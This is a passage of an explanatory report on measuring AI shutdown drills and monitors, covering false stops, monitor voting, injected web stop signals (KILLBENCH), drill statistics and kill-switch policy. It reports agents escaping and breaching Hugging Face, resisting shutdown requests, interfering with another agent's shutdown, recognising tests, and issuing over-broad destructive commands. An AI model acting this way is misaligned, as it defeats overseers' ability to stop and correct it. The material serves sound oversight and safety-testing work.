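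The Bureau can also compare its survey with an estimate built from births, deaths, migration and Medicare records. For children under five, the estimated 2020 undercount was 2.79% using the survey and 5.4% using the records. The two methods cover slightly different populations, but part of the gap is likely due to the census and the survey missing some of the same children. A family that leaves a baby off the census form may well forget to mention the baby to the survey interviewer.

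The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) criticises the survey on several grounds. The share of households without a completed interview rose from 3.6% in 2010 to 16.8% in 2020. The share of surveyed people whom the Bureau couldn't clearly match or rule out rose from 1.9% to 5.6%. A lack of independence or errors in matching could bias the results, but the published margins of error cover only sampling error. After the 2000 census, further checks showed that the Bureau had accepted many duplicate census records as correct, and correcting the error lowered the estimated undercount.

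The National Academies recommend recalculating the results under different plausible assumptions about matching and missing data, which the Census Bureau did for the 2000 census but not for 2010 or 2020. A shutdown tester with 80 tasks can do the same in an afternoon by varying the number of matches and the odds ratio, and then publish the range of totals.

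## Measuring false stops

Halt completeness measures only failures to stop. The fictional investment firm could score 100% by cutting the power to every machine it can reach, but that would also halt its payroll and its website. A shutdown test therefore also has to count the work that stopped when it shouldn't have.

### Three measures with one name

People use "false-stop rate" for at least three quantities, each with a different denominator:

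- The false-stop rate proper is the number of stops triggered without cause, divided by the number of years the system was in operation.
- The false-alarm share is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all alarms.
- The collateral share is the amount of out-of-scope work that a justified stop halted, divided by all the out-of-scope work running when the stop order went out.

The first two come from operating records. They differ because staff clear many false alarms without stopping anything, and because a stop can happen without an alarm, such as when somebody runs the wrong command. A short record proves little, since by the rule of three, a year without a false stop shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three a year.

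A drill can measure the collateral share if testers list the out-of-scope work beforehand. Suppose the example firm is running 600 out-of-scope programs, made up of 570 ordinary programs and the 30 portfolio assistants on clients' machines. The drill halts 18 of the ordinary programs because they share machines or credentials with AI tasks. It also halts all 30 assistants because they check their licences with a key that the stop order revoked. The collateral share is 48 of 600, or 8%, overall and 100% among the clients' assistants.

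After the drill, the firm gives the assistants a separate key. It also lets its monitoring software stop tasks without waiting for a person. These are the invented results for the years before and after:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 4 | 16 |
| False alarms | 16 | 16 |
| False-alarm share | 80% | 50% |
| False stops per year | 2 | 16 |
| Collateral share | 8% | 3% |

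False stops rose eightfold while the other two measures fell. The monitoring software raised 16 false alarms in each year, so it didn't get any better at avoiding them. Their share fell only because there were more real incidents.

Software makers often quote a fourth figure, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless activity that triggers a false alarm. The blog gu-log (2026) reports a rate of 0.4% for an early version of auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. That version missed 17% of dangerous actions. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 83% of its blocks would be false.

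Somebody also has to decide which alarms were false. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, separate mistaken signals, such as sunlight that a detector takes for fire, from real but unintended ones, such as a welder's flame. An authorised security test that looks like an attack resembles the second kind. A real alarm can also be wrongly dismissed as false. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found cases in which an agent's requests had reached outside services, but its failure to get the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it had never got out. Such mistakes inflate the false-alarm share, so the firm should recheck a sample of the alarms it labelled false and report undecided ones separately.

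### Stopping too much or leaving something running

Suppose one agent at the invented firm turns malicious. The firm wants to stop that agent and everything that came from it, 50 tasks in all, and let the other 1,950 listed tasks continue. If the firm's records of what each agent started are incomplete, as Lu warns they may be, it must decide how broad the stop should be.

| Tasks the firm stops | Malicious agent's tasks left running | Unrelated tasks halted |
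|---|---|---|
| Those that records link to the agent | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0 of 1,950 (0%) |
| Also those that used its credentials | 6 of 50 (12%) | 90 of 1,950 (5%) |
| Also those on the same machines | 2 of 50 (4%) | 390 of 1,950 (20%) |
| Everything | 0 of 50 (0%) | 1,950 of 1,950 (100%) |

Testers can show the trade-off by plotting the share of tasks wrongly left running against the share of unrelated tasks halted, with one point for each rule. A perfect rule would be at zero on both axes. The firm can discard any rule that does worse than another on both errors. Better records reduce both errors, whereas switching among the remaining rules reduces one and increases the other. Testers can measure both shares with planted tasks, because they know exactly which planted task started which.

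In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full system cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, so its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each error does. Let *L* be the expected harm from each malicious task left running, and *h* the harm from halting each unrelated task:

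total harm = *L* × tasks left running + *h* × unrelated tasks halted

Adding the credential rule stops 9 more of the malicious agent's tasks but also halts 90 unrelated ones, so it is worthwhile if *L* is more than 10 times *h*. Adding the machine rule is worthwhile if *L* is more than 75 times *h*, and stopping everything is worthwhile if *L* is more than 780 times *h*. If *L* is $100,000 and *h* is $500, the ratio is 200, so the firm should stop everything on the same machines, for an expected harm of $395,000.

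Interrupting some tasks can do far more harm than the average *h*. Suppose one of the unrelated tasks on those machines sends clients their pension payments, and interrupting it would do $500,000 of harm. The machine rule would then cost about $895,000, making the credential rule cheaper at $645,000. The firm could also leave the payment task running while somebody watches it, which would bring the cost of the machine rule back to about $395,000 if the task really is unrelated. A hospital or power company would have many such tasks, and the harm could rise steeply the longer they were down. It should list these tasks before a drill and decide who will do them by hand.

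Agents can also cause over-broad stops themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

### Spurious trips and voting

Engineers who design shutdown systems for industrial plants measure two kinds of error. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system doesn't act when it should, and the spurious trip rate is how often it acts when it shouldn't. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that the IEC 61511 standard requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate, and that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it.

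Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish the spurious operation of one component, the spurious trip of a safety function and the spurious shutdown of the plant. The equivalents for AI are a false alarm from one monitor, a false stop order and the loss of running work. Counting only lost work would leave out the near misses, which are false alarms and false stop orders that didn't interrupt any work.

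Plants often combine several sensors by voting. In one-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown. The system rarely fails to act, because both sensors would have to fail, but a fault in either can cause a false shutdown. In two-of-three voting, at least two of the three sensors have to signal for a shutdown, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors that trigger stop orders. Let *d* be the rate at which each monitor fails unnoticed, *T* the time between tests of the monitors, *s* the rate at which each triggers falsely, and *R* the time needed to clear a false signal. Let β be the share of failures that come from a shared cause and affect every monitor at once. The standard approximations are:

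| Voting | Probability of failing to act | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | *dT*/2 | *s* |
| One of two | ((1 − β)*dT*)²/3 + β*dT*/2 | (2 − β)*s* |
| Two of three | ((1 − β)*dT*)² + β*dT*/2 | 6((1 − β)*s*)²*R* + β*s* |

The squared terms represent two monitors failing independently, and the terms that begin with β represent failures from a shared cause. The 6 is there because any of three monitors can trigger first, and either of the other two can then trigger before staff clear the first signal.

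Suppose each of the invented firm's monitors fails unnoticed once in five years and gives a false signal four times a year. Staff test the monitors every three months and take a day to clear each false signal.

| Voting | Fails to act, no shared causes | Fails to act, β = 10% | False stops per year, no shared causes | False stops per year, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4 | 4 |
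| One of two | 0.08% | 0.32% | 8 | 7.6 |
| Two of three | 0.25% | 0.45% | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Two-of-three voting fails to act less often than a single monitor and causes fewer false stops. It is slightly more likely to fail to act than one-of-two voting, but causes less than a tenth as many false stops.

Shared causes remove much of the benefit. With β at only 10%, one-of-two voting is almost four times as likely to fail to act as it would be with independent monitors, and two-of-three voting has more than twice as many false stops. However, exida points out that shared causes reduce false trips in one-of-two voting, because the two sensors then trip together instead of separately.

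A scoring method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, gives a β of 0.3 to a system with the worst score in every category. At that value, the invented firm's two-of-three system would fail to act 0.9% of the time and cause 1.3 false stops a year. AI monitors could easily share a larger fraction of their failures. Three monitors that use the same model and read the same log will probably miss the same disguised attack and flag the same harmless security test. If β is 1, three monitors are no better than one. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that failures to act and false stops may also need different values of β, because a stuck valve, for example, can fail to close but can't close too early.

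This dependence can be strong. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and that it caught 8 attacks every time and 20 never. It caught the other 12 at least once each, so its average catch rate was at least 23%. If the runs had been independent, with the same catch rate for every attack, about 3 attacks at most would have escaped all ten runs, instead of 20.

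The formulas also assume that monitors miss things because they have broken down. A working AI monitor can still miss an attack it doesn't recognise, so the calculated chance of failing to act is probably too low. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical calculations can produce very good but highly unrealistic figures.

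### KILLBENCH and harmless agents

The KILLBENCH benchmark measures both errors for stop signals written into web pages. A website's owner can't revoke a visiting agent's access to its model, but can add text meant to make the agent halt. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) gave web agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, and placed a stop signal in the second page each agent opened. They compared four signals: a direct command, a legal warning citing computer-misuse laws, a character string optimised to cause refusal, and AutoGuard, a text designed to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate.

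A halt counted only if the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the signal. Among agents that hadn't already refused, AutoGuard halted an average of 47.1%, the command 46.3%, the warning 22.6% and the character string 3.7%. Results varied widely between agents. AutoGuard halted 98% of image-reading agents that used the model Grok-4.3, but only 16.4% of agents whose instructions told them to ignore such signals.

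Lee and colleagues also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents, all running GPT-5.2. The halting rates below are for the same model and include harmful tasks that it refused before it encountered a signal.

| Signal | Malicious agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Character string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

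AutoGuard halts more malicious agents than the legal warning and loses fewer harmless tasks, so a site owner could discard the warning. Compared with AutoGuard, the command halts about 3 more of every 100 malicious agents but loses 21 more of every 100 harmless tasks. If malicious and harmless agents were equally common, the command would be better only if a malicious agent did more than seven times as much harm as a lost task. If harmless agents were a thousand times as common, a malicious agent would have to do more than 7,000 times as much harm.

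Some of the lost tasks were probably failures rather than stops, since task completion fell 30 points with the character string even though almost no agents halted. The study also ensured that every agent read the signal unless it had already refused, and it ran each test only once.

These results are mainly relevant to an operator who sends the same "stop" message to every agent and relies on the models to work out which ones it applies to. They don't measure stops the operator enforces directly, by revoking chosen agents' access whether or not they comply.

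### Pausing when nobody is sure

OpenAI's 30-minute rule turns every alarm that responders can't "conclusively" dismiss in time into a stop, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The number of false stops that come from alarms is then

false alarms per year × share that responders can't clear in time

Suppose a much larger company has 200 false alarms and 10 real ones a year. If responders clear 90% of the false alarms in time, the rule causes 20 false stops. The opposite rule, which lets activity continue until somebody confirms the danger, would cause almost no false stops. But if responders could confirm only six of the real alarms within 30 minutes, the other four incidents would continue past the deadline.

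The false-alarm share is 200 of 210 (95%) with or without the rule, but the rule makes the number of false stops depend on how quickly responders investigate. If harder cases cut the share of false alarms cleared in time from 90% to 70%, false stops triple from 20 to 60. A lower false-stop rate could also mean that the deadline is leading responders to clear alarms too readily.

OpenAI tries to filter out false alarms before they reach a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first layer of monitoring allows some false alarms so that it misses less, and AI reviewers and investigators then examine what it flags. OpenAI also sends them a random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag, which helps find what that layer missed.

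OpenAI replayed the July break-in at Hugging Face to test its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If responders had followed the rule, they would have paused the agents within about an hour of the escape. But a replay of one known attack can't show how many false alarms the same settings would cause in an ordinary month.

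### Hesitation and the cost of a stop

Fear of a false stop can make operators wait too long. Some hesitation is reasonable when stops are expensive. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *A* the harm from letting a real incident continue and *B* the harm from a false stop. Stopping does less expected harm if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If *A* is $1 million and *B* is $200,000, responders should stop only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 17%. If *B* is $20,000, the threshold falls to 2%.

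Broad stops can be very disruptive. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of its research and decided separately when each piece could resume, and a significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August. A software executive argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that halting a company's systems to stop one agent can do more damage than the incident.

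Frequent harmless alerts may also make people less careful. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's commands, with one dangerous command hidden among them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

One way to reduce the harm from false stops is to make each stop narrower. *Microreboot*, a study of a prototype auction website, found that restarting the whole server program caused an average of 3,917 failed requests, while restarting a single component caused 78. At that ratio, 50 component restarts cause about as many failed requests as one full restart, so the narrower method would be no worse even if 49 out of 50 restarts (98%) were false alarms. This assumes that a component restart fixes the fault, which is less likely if the fault is an agent that has copied its work elsewhere.

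AI companies already use narrow stops. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) pauses one session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often. Claude Code's auto mode blocks individual actions and asks the user to approve further actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

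Rehearsing restarts also lowers the cost of false stops. If practice cuts the invented firm's recovery time from eight hours to one, a false stop might cost about an eighth as much. However, Ye notes that restarting gives people more opportunities for error. A drill should therefore continue until normal work has resumed, and testers should record how long recovery took and what went wrong.

Narrow stops need good records of which tasks belong together, so they are most likely to fail where the firm knows least about how tasks are related. The firm can start with a narrow stop and widen it if related activity continues, much as the system in *Microreboot* restarts larger and larger parts of the website until the fault disappears. But each narrow attempt would give agents that multiply quickly more time to do so, so a broad stop with a well-rehearsed restart is probably better against them.

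## How many drills to run and how to report the result

One drill shows how a system behaved once, under one set of conditions. An organisation needs several drills under different conditions to predict how the next stop order will go, and it has to decide which drills are worth the disruption.

### Choosing the drills

The invented investment firm begins by listing what could vary. All of these options are made up.

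| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Stop path | Stop controller, revoking credentials, cutting the network, switching off machines |
| Region | New York, London, Singapore |
| Load | Quiet night, ordinary day, end of quarter |
| Failure during the drill | None, stop controller offline, one region unreachable, login service slow, registry a day out of date, senior responder unavailable |

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 216 combinations, which would take 18 years to test at one drill a month. Software testers often shorten such lists by pairwise testing, in which every pair of options from different categories appears in at least one test. The firm could do this with 24 drills over two years, which is the minimum because the four stop paths and six failure conditions alone make 24 pairs. Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as a network cut that fails only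 in Singapore at the end of a quarter. The firm should therefore add drills for any larger combinations it is worried about.

Rarely used stop paths, such as cutting the power, deserve extra attention because nobody notices when they break. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A firm that relies on a power cut as its last resort should therefore include the generators and batteries in the drill. It also shouldn't count on the government to cut the power, since the paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly.

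If the firm also sends agents a request to stop, it should vary the wording, the task and the timing. A drill that always interrupts the same job at the same point could miss most of the variation in how often agents comply. *ShutdownMod* reports that the model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests during one set of programming tasks and 11.7% during another. In the second set, its failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start of a task to 2.9% near the end. In the first set, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end.

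Some drills should use a forged stop order, which agents should ignore. When the researchers hid a shutdown request in files that agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. These agents had no way to check who sent a request. Without such a check, Qwen also failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests in the second set of tasks, so its resistance to forged orders counts little in its favor.

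In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a small drill that most organisations could run. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, someone withdraws the agent's permission. Testers then check, without relying on the dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer worked and the child tasks ended. Stopping an agent in the middle of its work tests much more than stopping an idle one.

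Announced drills are safer and are enough to test whether the software works. Unannounced drills also test whether staff notice the problem, agree to shut the systems down and find someone with permission to do it. A few people need to know about an unannounced drill in advance so that they can call it off. The firm should also keep any advance notice from its AI agents, many of which can probably read staff calendars and email.

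Whether to run a drill on the live system or on a copy depends mainly on what could go wrong. Replacing the key that signs every login token might lock out the whole firm, so engineers should try it on a copy first. But a copy may leave out the forgotten schedules and credentials that are likely to cause failures. The firm could run all 24 drills on a copy and repeat a few on the live system each year, beginning with one department. It should report the two sets of results separately.

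### What twelve clean drills can show

A drill fails if it misses any threshold that the organisation wrote down beforehand. Suppose the invented firm has run twelve drills without a failure. If the drills are independent, the exact formula for a clean sample of tasks also gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance that a drill fails:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

A firm that passes all twelve of its shutdown drills can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that more than one stop order in five would fail. A system that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing all twelve. To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the firm would need 29 drills without a failure. It would need 59 to show that the rate is below 5% and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At one drill a month, 299 drills would take almost 25 years.

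A failed drill raises the upper bound. If the invented firm's thirteenth drill is the one that left two listed tasks running after an hour, the bound rises from 22% to about 32%.

These figures apply only to the kind of drill the firm ran. It could automate a small drill and run it 299 times in a weekend, but if every run stopped the same agent on the same machine, the firm would mostly learn about that agent and that machine. *ShutdownMod* addresses a similar problem. Its main experiment has 63,000 tests, but they come from only 150 tasks and recorded sessions, so it calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. Treating every test as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are.

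Old drills also lose value as the system changes. If the firm replaced its stop controller after the eighth of twelve drills, only four drills tested the new one, and four clean drills give an upper bound of 53%. Counting all twelve assumes that the new controller is exactly as reliable as the old one, which is what the later drills are supposed to check. As a compromise, the firm could count each old drill as half a drill, which gives the equivalent of eight clean drills and a bound of 31%. The weight of one-half is a judgment, so the firm should publish it.

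A change to the system can affect some stop paths more than others. Replacing a controller probably has little effect on whether the generators will shut down, so earlier drills of that stop path may still count. A new model could greatly affect how well shutdown requests work but hardly affect a power switch. Before the first drill, the firm should write down which changes will restart the count for each stop path. Otherwise staff will be tempted to call a change minor once they see how many clean drills they would lose.

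AI systems change so often that few organisations will run 299 comparable drills. I would therefore get more from each drill by recording how many tasks stopped, when they stopped and which part of the stop failed, as well as whether the drill passed.

### Tests that cover only part of the system

Functional safety engineers have a similar problem with shutdown valves, which they can't fully close without halting the plant. They often combine frequent partial tests, such as moving the valve a little, with a full test every few years. Proof-test coverage is the share of dangerous hidden failures that a test would reveal, whereas test coverage is based on a count of tasks.

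A hidden failure at the invented firm might be a stop controller that has lost permission to act in one cloud account. Nobody would notice until the firm gave a stop order. Let λ be the number of hidden failures per year, *C* the proof-test coverage of the partial test, *T*₁ the time between partial tests and *T*₂ the time between full tests. A failure that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half of the relevant interval on average, so the average chance of failure on demand is approximately

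*C*λ*T*₁/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*T*₂/2

Suppose the firm has 0.1 hidden failures a year, runs quarterly tests that reveal 70% of them, and runs a full test every five years. The two parts are:

- 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.9% from failures that the quarterly test can reveal
- 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 7.5% from failures that only the full test can reveal

The total is about 8%, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the part that the quarterly tests leave out. The chance that this part has failed grows between full tests and reaches about 14% just before one is due.

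| Change to the testing | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4% |
| Partial tests every week instead of every quarter | 7.6% |
| Partial tests that reveal 90% of hidden failures | 3.6% |
| Full tests every year instead of every five years | 2.4% |

Weekly tests would take thirteen times as much work as quarterly ones, for very little benefit. The firm would do better to find out what its quarterly test leaves out. For instance, if the test only sends the stop order and counts the tasks that end, the firm could add a check that revoked credentials no longer work.

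The 70% is the weakest number in the calculation. The firm could estimate it by breaking ten parts of the stop machinery on a copy, one at a time, and counting how many of the faults the quarterly test detects. If the test detects seven, the 95% interval for its coverage runs from about 35% to 93%, so the estimate would be rough. The formula also assumes that failures appear at a steady rate, but software tends to break when somebody changes it, so the firm should test after every significant change as well as every quarter.

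### Agents that recognise a test or interfere with another's shutdown

All of these calculations assume that a drill resembles an emergency, which is false if agents behave differently when they recognise a drill. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model often considered that it might be in an alignment test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, although this finding doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse outside a test. Running more drills of the same kind won't help, because even 299 clean drills would give a 1% bound only for occasions that agents take to be drills.

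Testers can make drills harder to recognise by building them from real work. In *ShutdownMod*, outside judges found tests based on recorded conversations with software developers much less recognisable than tests based on standard benchmark tasks. The invented firm could similarly interrupt ordinary jobs at random times, choosing jobs it can safely repeat.

A September 2026 study of multi-agent systems reported that agents can also interfere with another agent's shutdown. A drill that stops an agent working alone can't reveal this, and one that stops every agent at once may not, since no agent is left to interfere. The invented firm needs some drills that stop half of a team while the other half keeps working. Testers would check whether the stopped agents' work resumed and compare the result with a drill in which the same agents worked alone.

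Homeland Security Newswire proposed a stand-down drill in November 2026 that agents would have to pass as a team before getting any system access. Defence buyers would make such requirements a condition of purchase. Testing agents as a team makes sense because the July agents cooperated through a message board. But agents with no access have little to lose in a drill, so I think a firm would also have to repeat the drill each time it widened their access.

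To test stops that the operator enforces, testers can replace the agent with a script, so they don't have to consider what an agent believes. The script ignores requests to stop, tries to restart and keeps trying its old credential. It behaves the same way in every drill, and it is harmless if it runs in a test account. Its main limitation is that it tries only what the testers thought of.

A drill with cooperative agents is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If agents that comply with the order still leave tasks running, agents that resist will probably leave at least as many. A clean drill shows that the registry, the stop order and the access controls work when nothing opposes them. This is useful because many failures are ordinary faults, such as forgotten schedules, but it is only weak evidence that the shutdown would work on an agent that has prepared for the order.

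### What governments ask for

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, they recommend building ways to stop agent activity quickly, testing these controls with people and AI before relying on them, and running drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They warn against using AI for adversarial testing where its out-of-scope actions could harm critical systems.

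According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also call for organisations to check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, and to replay the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, both of which a firm could use as drill scenarios. The practices on testing and drills give no number of drills, interval or pass mark, but National Law Review still expects courts and others to use the document as a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

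California has gone further on verification. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. One option the agency had to assess was a mandatory "kill switch" for the most capable models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. The order didn't require any company to build one. Ongoing verification makes sense because old drills lose value as systems change.

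The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations released on 18 November, including verified protocols for shutting models down and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut down their models. These are still proposals, and state legislators can't introduce bills until 7 December.

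The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model's output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. After an emergency order, a company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would then verify this by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

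The bill does not require drills, and its only time limit for a halt is "as soon as practicable". It also excludes structured testing from the incidents that companies must report, so they would probably not have to report that an agent sabotaged a shutdown during a drill, although regulators would surely want to know.

The U.S. House record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. As of early December it has not passed into law, and it will lapse if it doesn't before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. IT Brew mentions a separate Senate proposal, announced in September, for an "emergency button". Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that kill-switch measures could win large majorities in both parties. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

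### A one-page report form

Because no official form is available, the hypothetical firm writes its own. All the figures below are invented, including the pass marks, which the firm set before the drill.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drill | Live system, announced, ordinary weekday, order sent through the stop controller |
| Changes since last drill | New version of the model behind the report-writing agents, so the count of clean drills for stop requests restarts at zero |
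| Scope | 2,000 listed tasks (1,200 on own servers, 650 in rented cloud, 150 at outside provider) and all unlisted tasks in those places |
| Pass marks | At least 95% halt completeness after 60 minutes, and all 40 tasks that can trade, send money or create credentials stopped |
| Time to full halt | More than 60 minutes. Exposure from listed tasks: 670 to 6,200 task-minutes |
| Known-stop fraction | 85% after 1 minute, 98.5% after 10, 99.9% after 60. No sampling error, but 150 tasks depend on the provider's logs. High-access tasks: 38 of 40 |
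| Residual activity | 212 connections to addresses not on the permitted list, 205 of them from tasks known to be running. The 60-minute watch had a 15% chance of detecting a task that makes contact about every six hours |
| Discovery of unlisted tasks | 90 found by three sweeps. The first two found 32 of 40 planted tasks (95% interval 64% to 91%) |
| Estimated unlisted tasks | 99 (84 to 115) if the first two sweeps are independent, or 135 (about 100 to 300) from all three sweeps, allowing for some dependence |
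| Halt completeness after 60 minutes | 97.3% to 98.2% with 99 unlisted tasks, 95.6% to 98.2% with 135, 88.8% to 98.3% with 300 |
| False stops | 48 of 600 out-of-scope programs halted (8%), including all 30 client assistants. 2 false stops in the past year (95% interval 0.2 to 7.2). 16 of 20 alarms false (56% to 94%) |
| Assumptions | Testers matched tasks correctly, the provider's logs are accurate, planted tasks resemble real ones, and no task was invisible to every sweep |
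| Unexplained activity | 7 connections with no known source, and 10 unlisted tasks from the network sweep whose state nobody checked |
| Beyond reach | 30 client installations and a copy that a former client may have kept |
| Result | **Failed.** One task that can trade or send money and one that can create credentials were still running |

The drill fails because of the two high-access tasks. The firm also hasn't shown that it met the 95% mark for halt completeness, because with 300 unlisted tasks the figure could be as low as 88.8%. Reporting only "97.3%" would make halt completeness look like a comfortable pass. Checking the ten tasks from the network sweep would be an easy next step, and tracing the seven unexplained connections might reveal more tasks.

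### A single score, and how to inflate it

A board that receives this form may well ask for a single score, which is easy to compare from one drill to the next. A single score also forces the firm to state how much it values each measure, and prevents managers from quoting only the measures that improved.

When measures are averaged into one score, a good result on one can offset a dangerous result on another. Suppose the invented firm averages its known-stop fraction (99.9%), the lower figure for halt completeness with 99 unlisted tasks (97.3%) and the share of out-of-scope work left undisturbed (92%). The score is 96.4%. Giving the client assistants their own licence key would raise it to 98.1%. Stopping the leftover task that can create credentials would raise it by only about 0.03 points, although that task may be able to undo much of the halt.

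Different weights would help with this example, but somebody would have to choose them, and the average would still hide the uncertainty. It is better to summarize the drill by its worst result. The drill passes only if it meets every pass mark, and otherwise the report names the marks it missed or couldn't show it had met. This gives the board a short answer, and a good result on one measure can't offset a bad result on another. The summary does little to show gradual improvement, so the board would have to read the form to see that.

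Any published measure also gives staff a reason to improve the number instead of the system.

| Measure | How to make it look better | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full halt | Drill on a quiet night, or start the clock when the first machine responds | A time chosen at random by an outsider, and the log of when the operator submitted the order |
| Known-stop fraction | Remove difficult tasks from the registry before the drill, or start hundreds of short-lived ones | A copy of the registry from a week earlier, and the number of tasks still running |
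| Residual activity | Permit a long list of addresses, or stop watching early | The permitted list, and a known AI task that should set off the alarm |
| Discovery of unlisted tasks | Search less, or add finds to the registry just before the drill | Hours searched, and the detection rate for planted tasks |
| False stops | Label doubtful alarms real, or declare halted work in scope afterwards | A recheck of past alarms, and a list of out-of-scope work saved before the drill |

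Discovery has the worst incentives of the five because a team that finds 90 unlisted tasks looks more careless than one that finds 5, even if the second team barely searched. The firm should judge the search team by the share of planted tasks it finds, and the people who run the registry by the estimated number of unlisted tasks.

Staff can also game the result by repeating a drill they know will pass or by choosing a favorable statistical method. The invented firm, for example, would get a better result if it reported only the estimate of 99 unlisted tasks and left out the third sweep. Writing down the method in advance prevents this, at least if somebody outside the team keeps the document.

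An outside auditor could choose the scenario and time of each drill, but a METR staff member told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself and have the power to revoke their licences. A firm that hires its own auditor can get part of the same benefit by fixing the fee in advance and agreeing to publish the form whatever the result.
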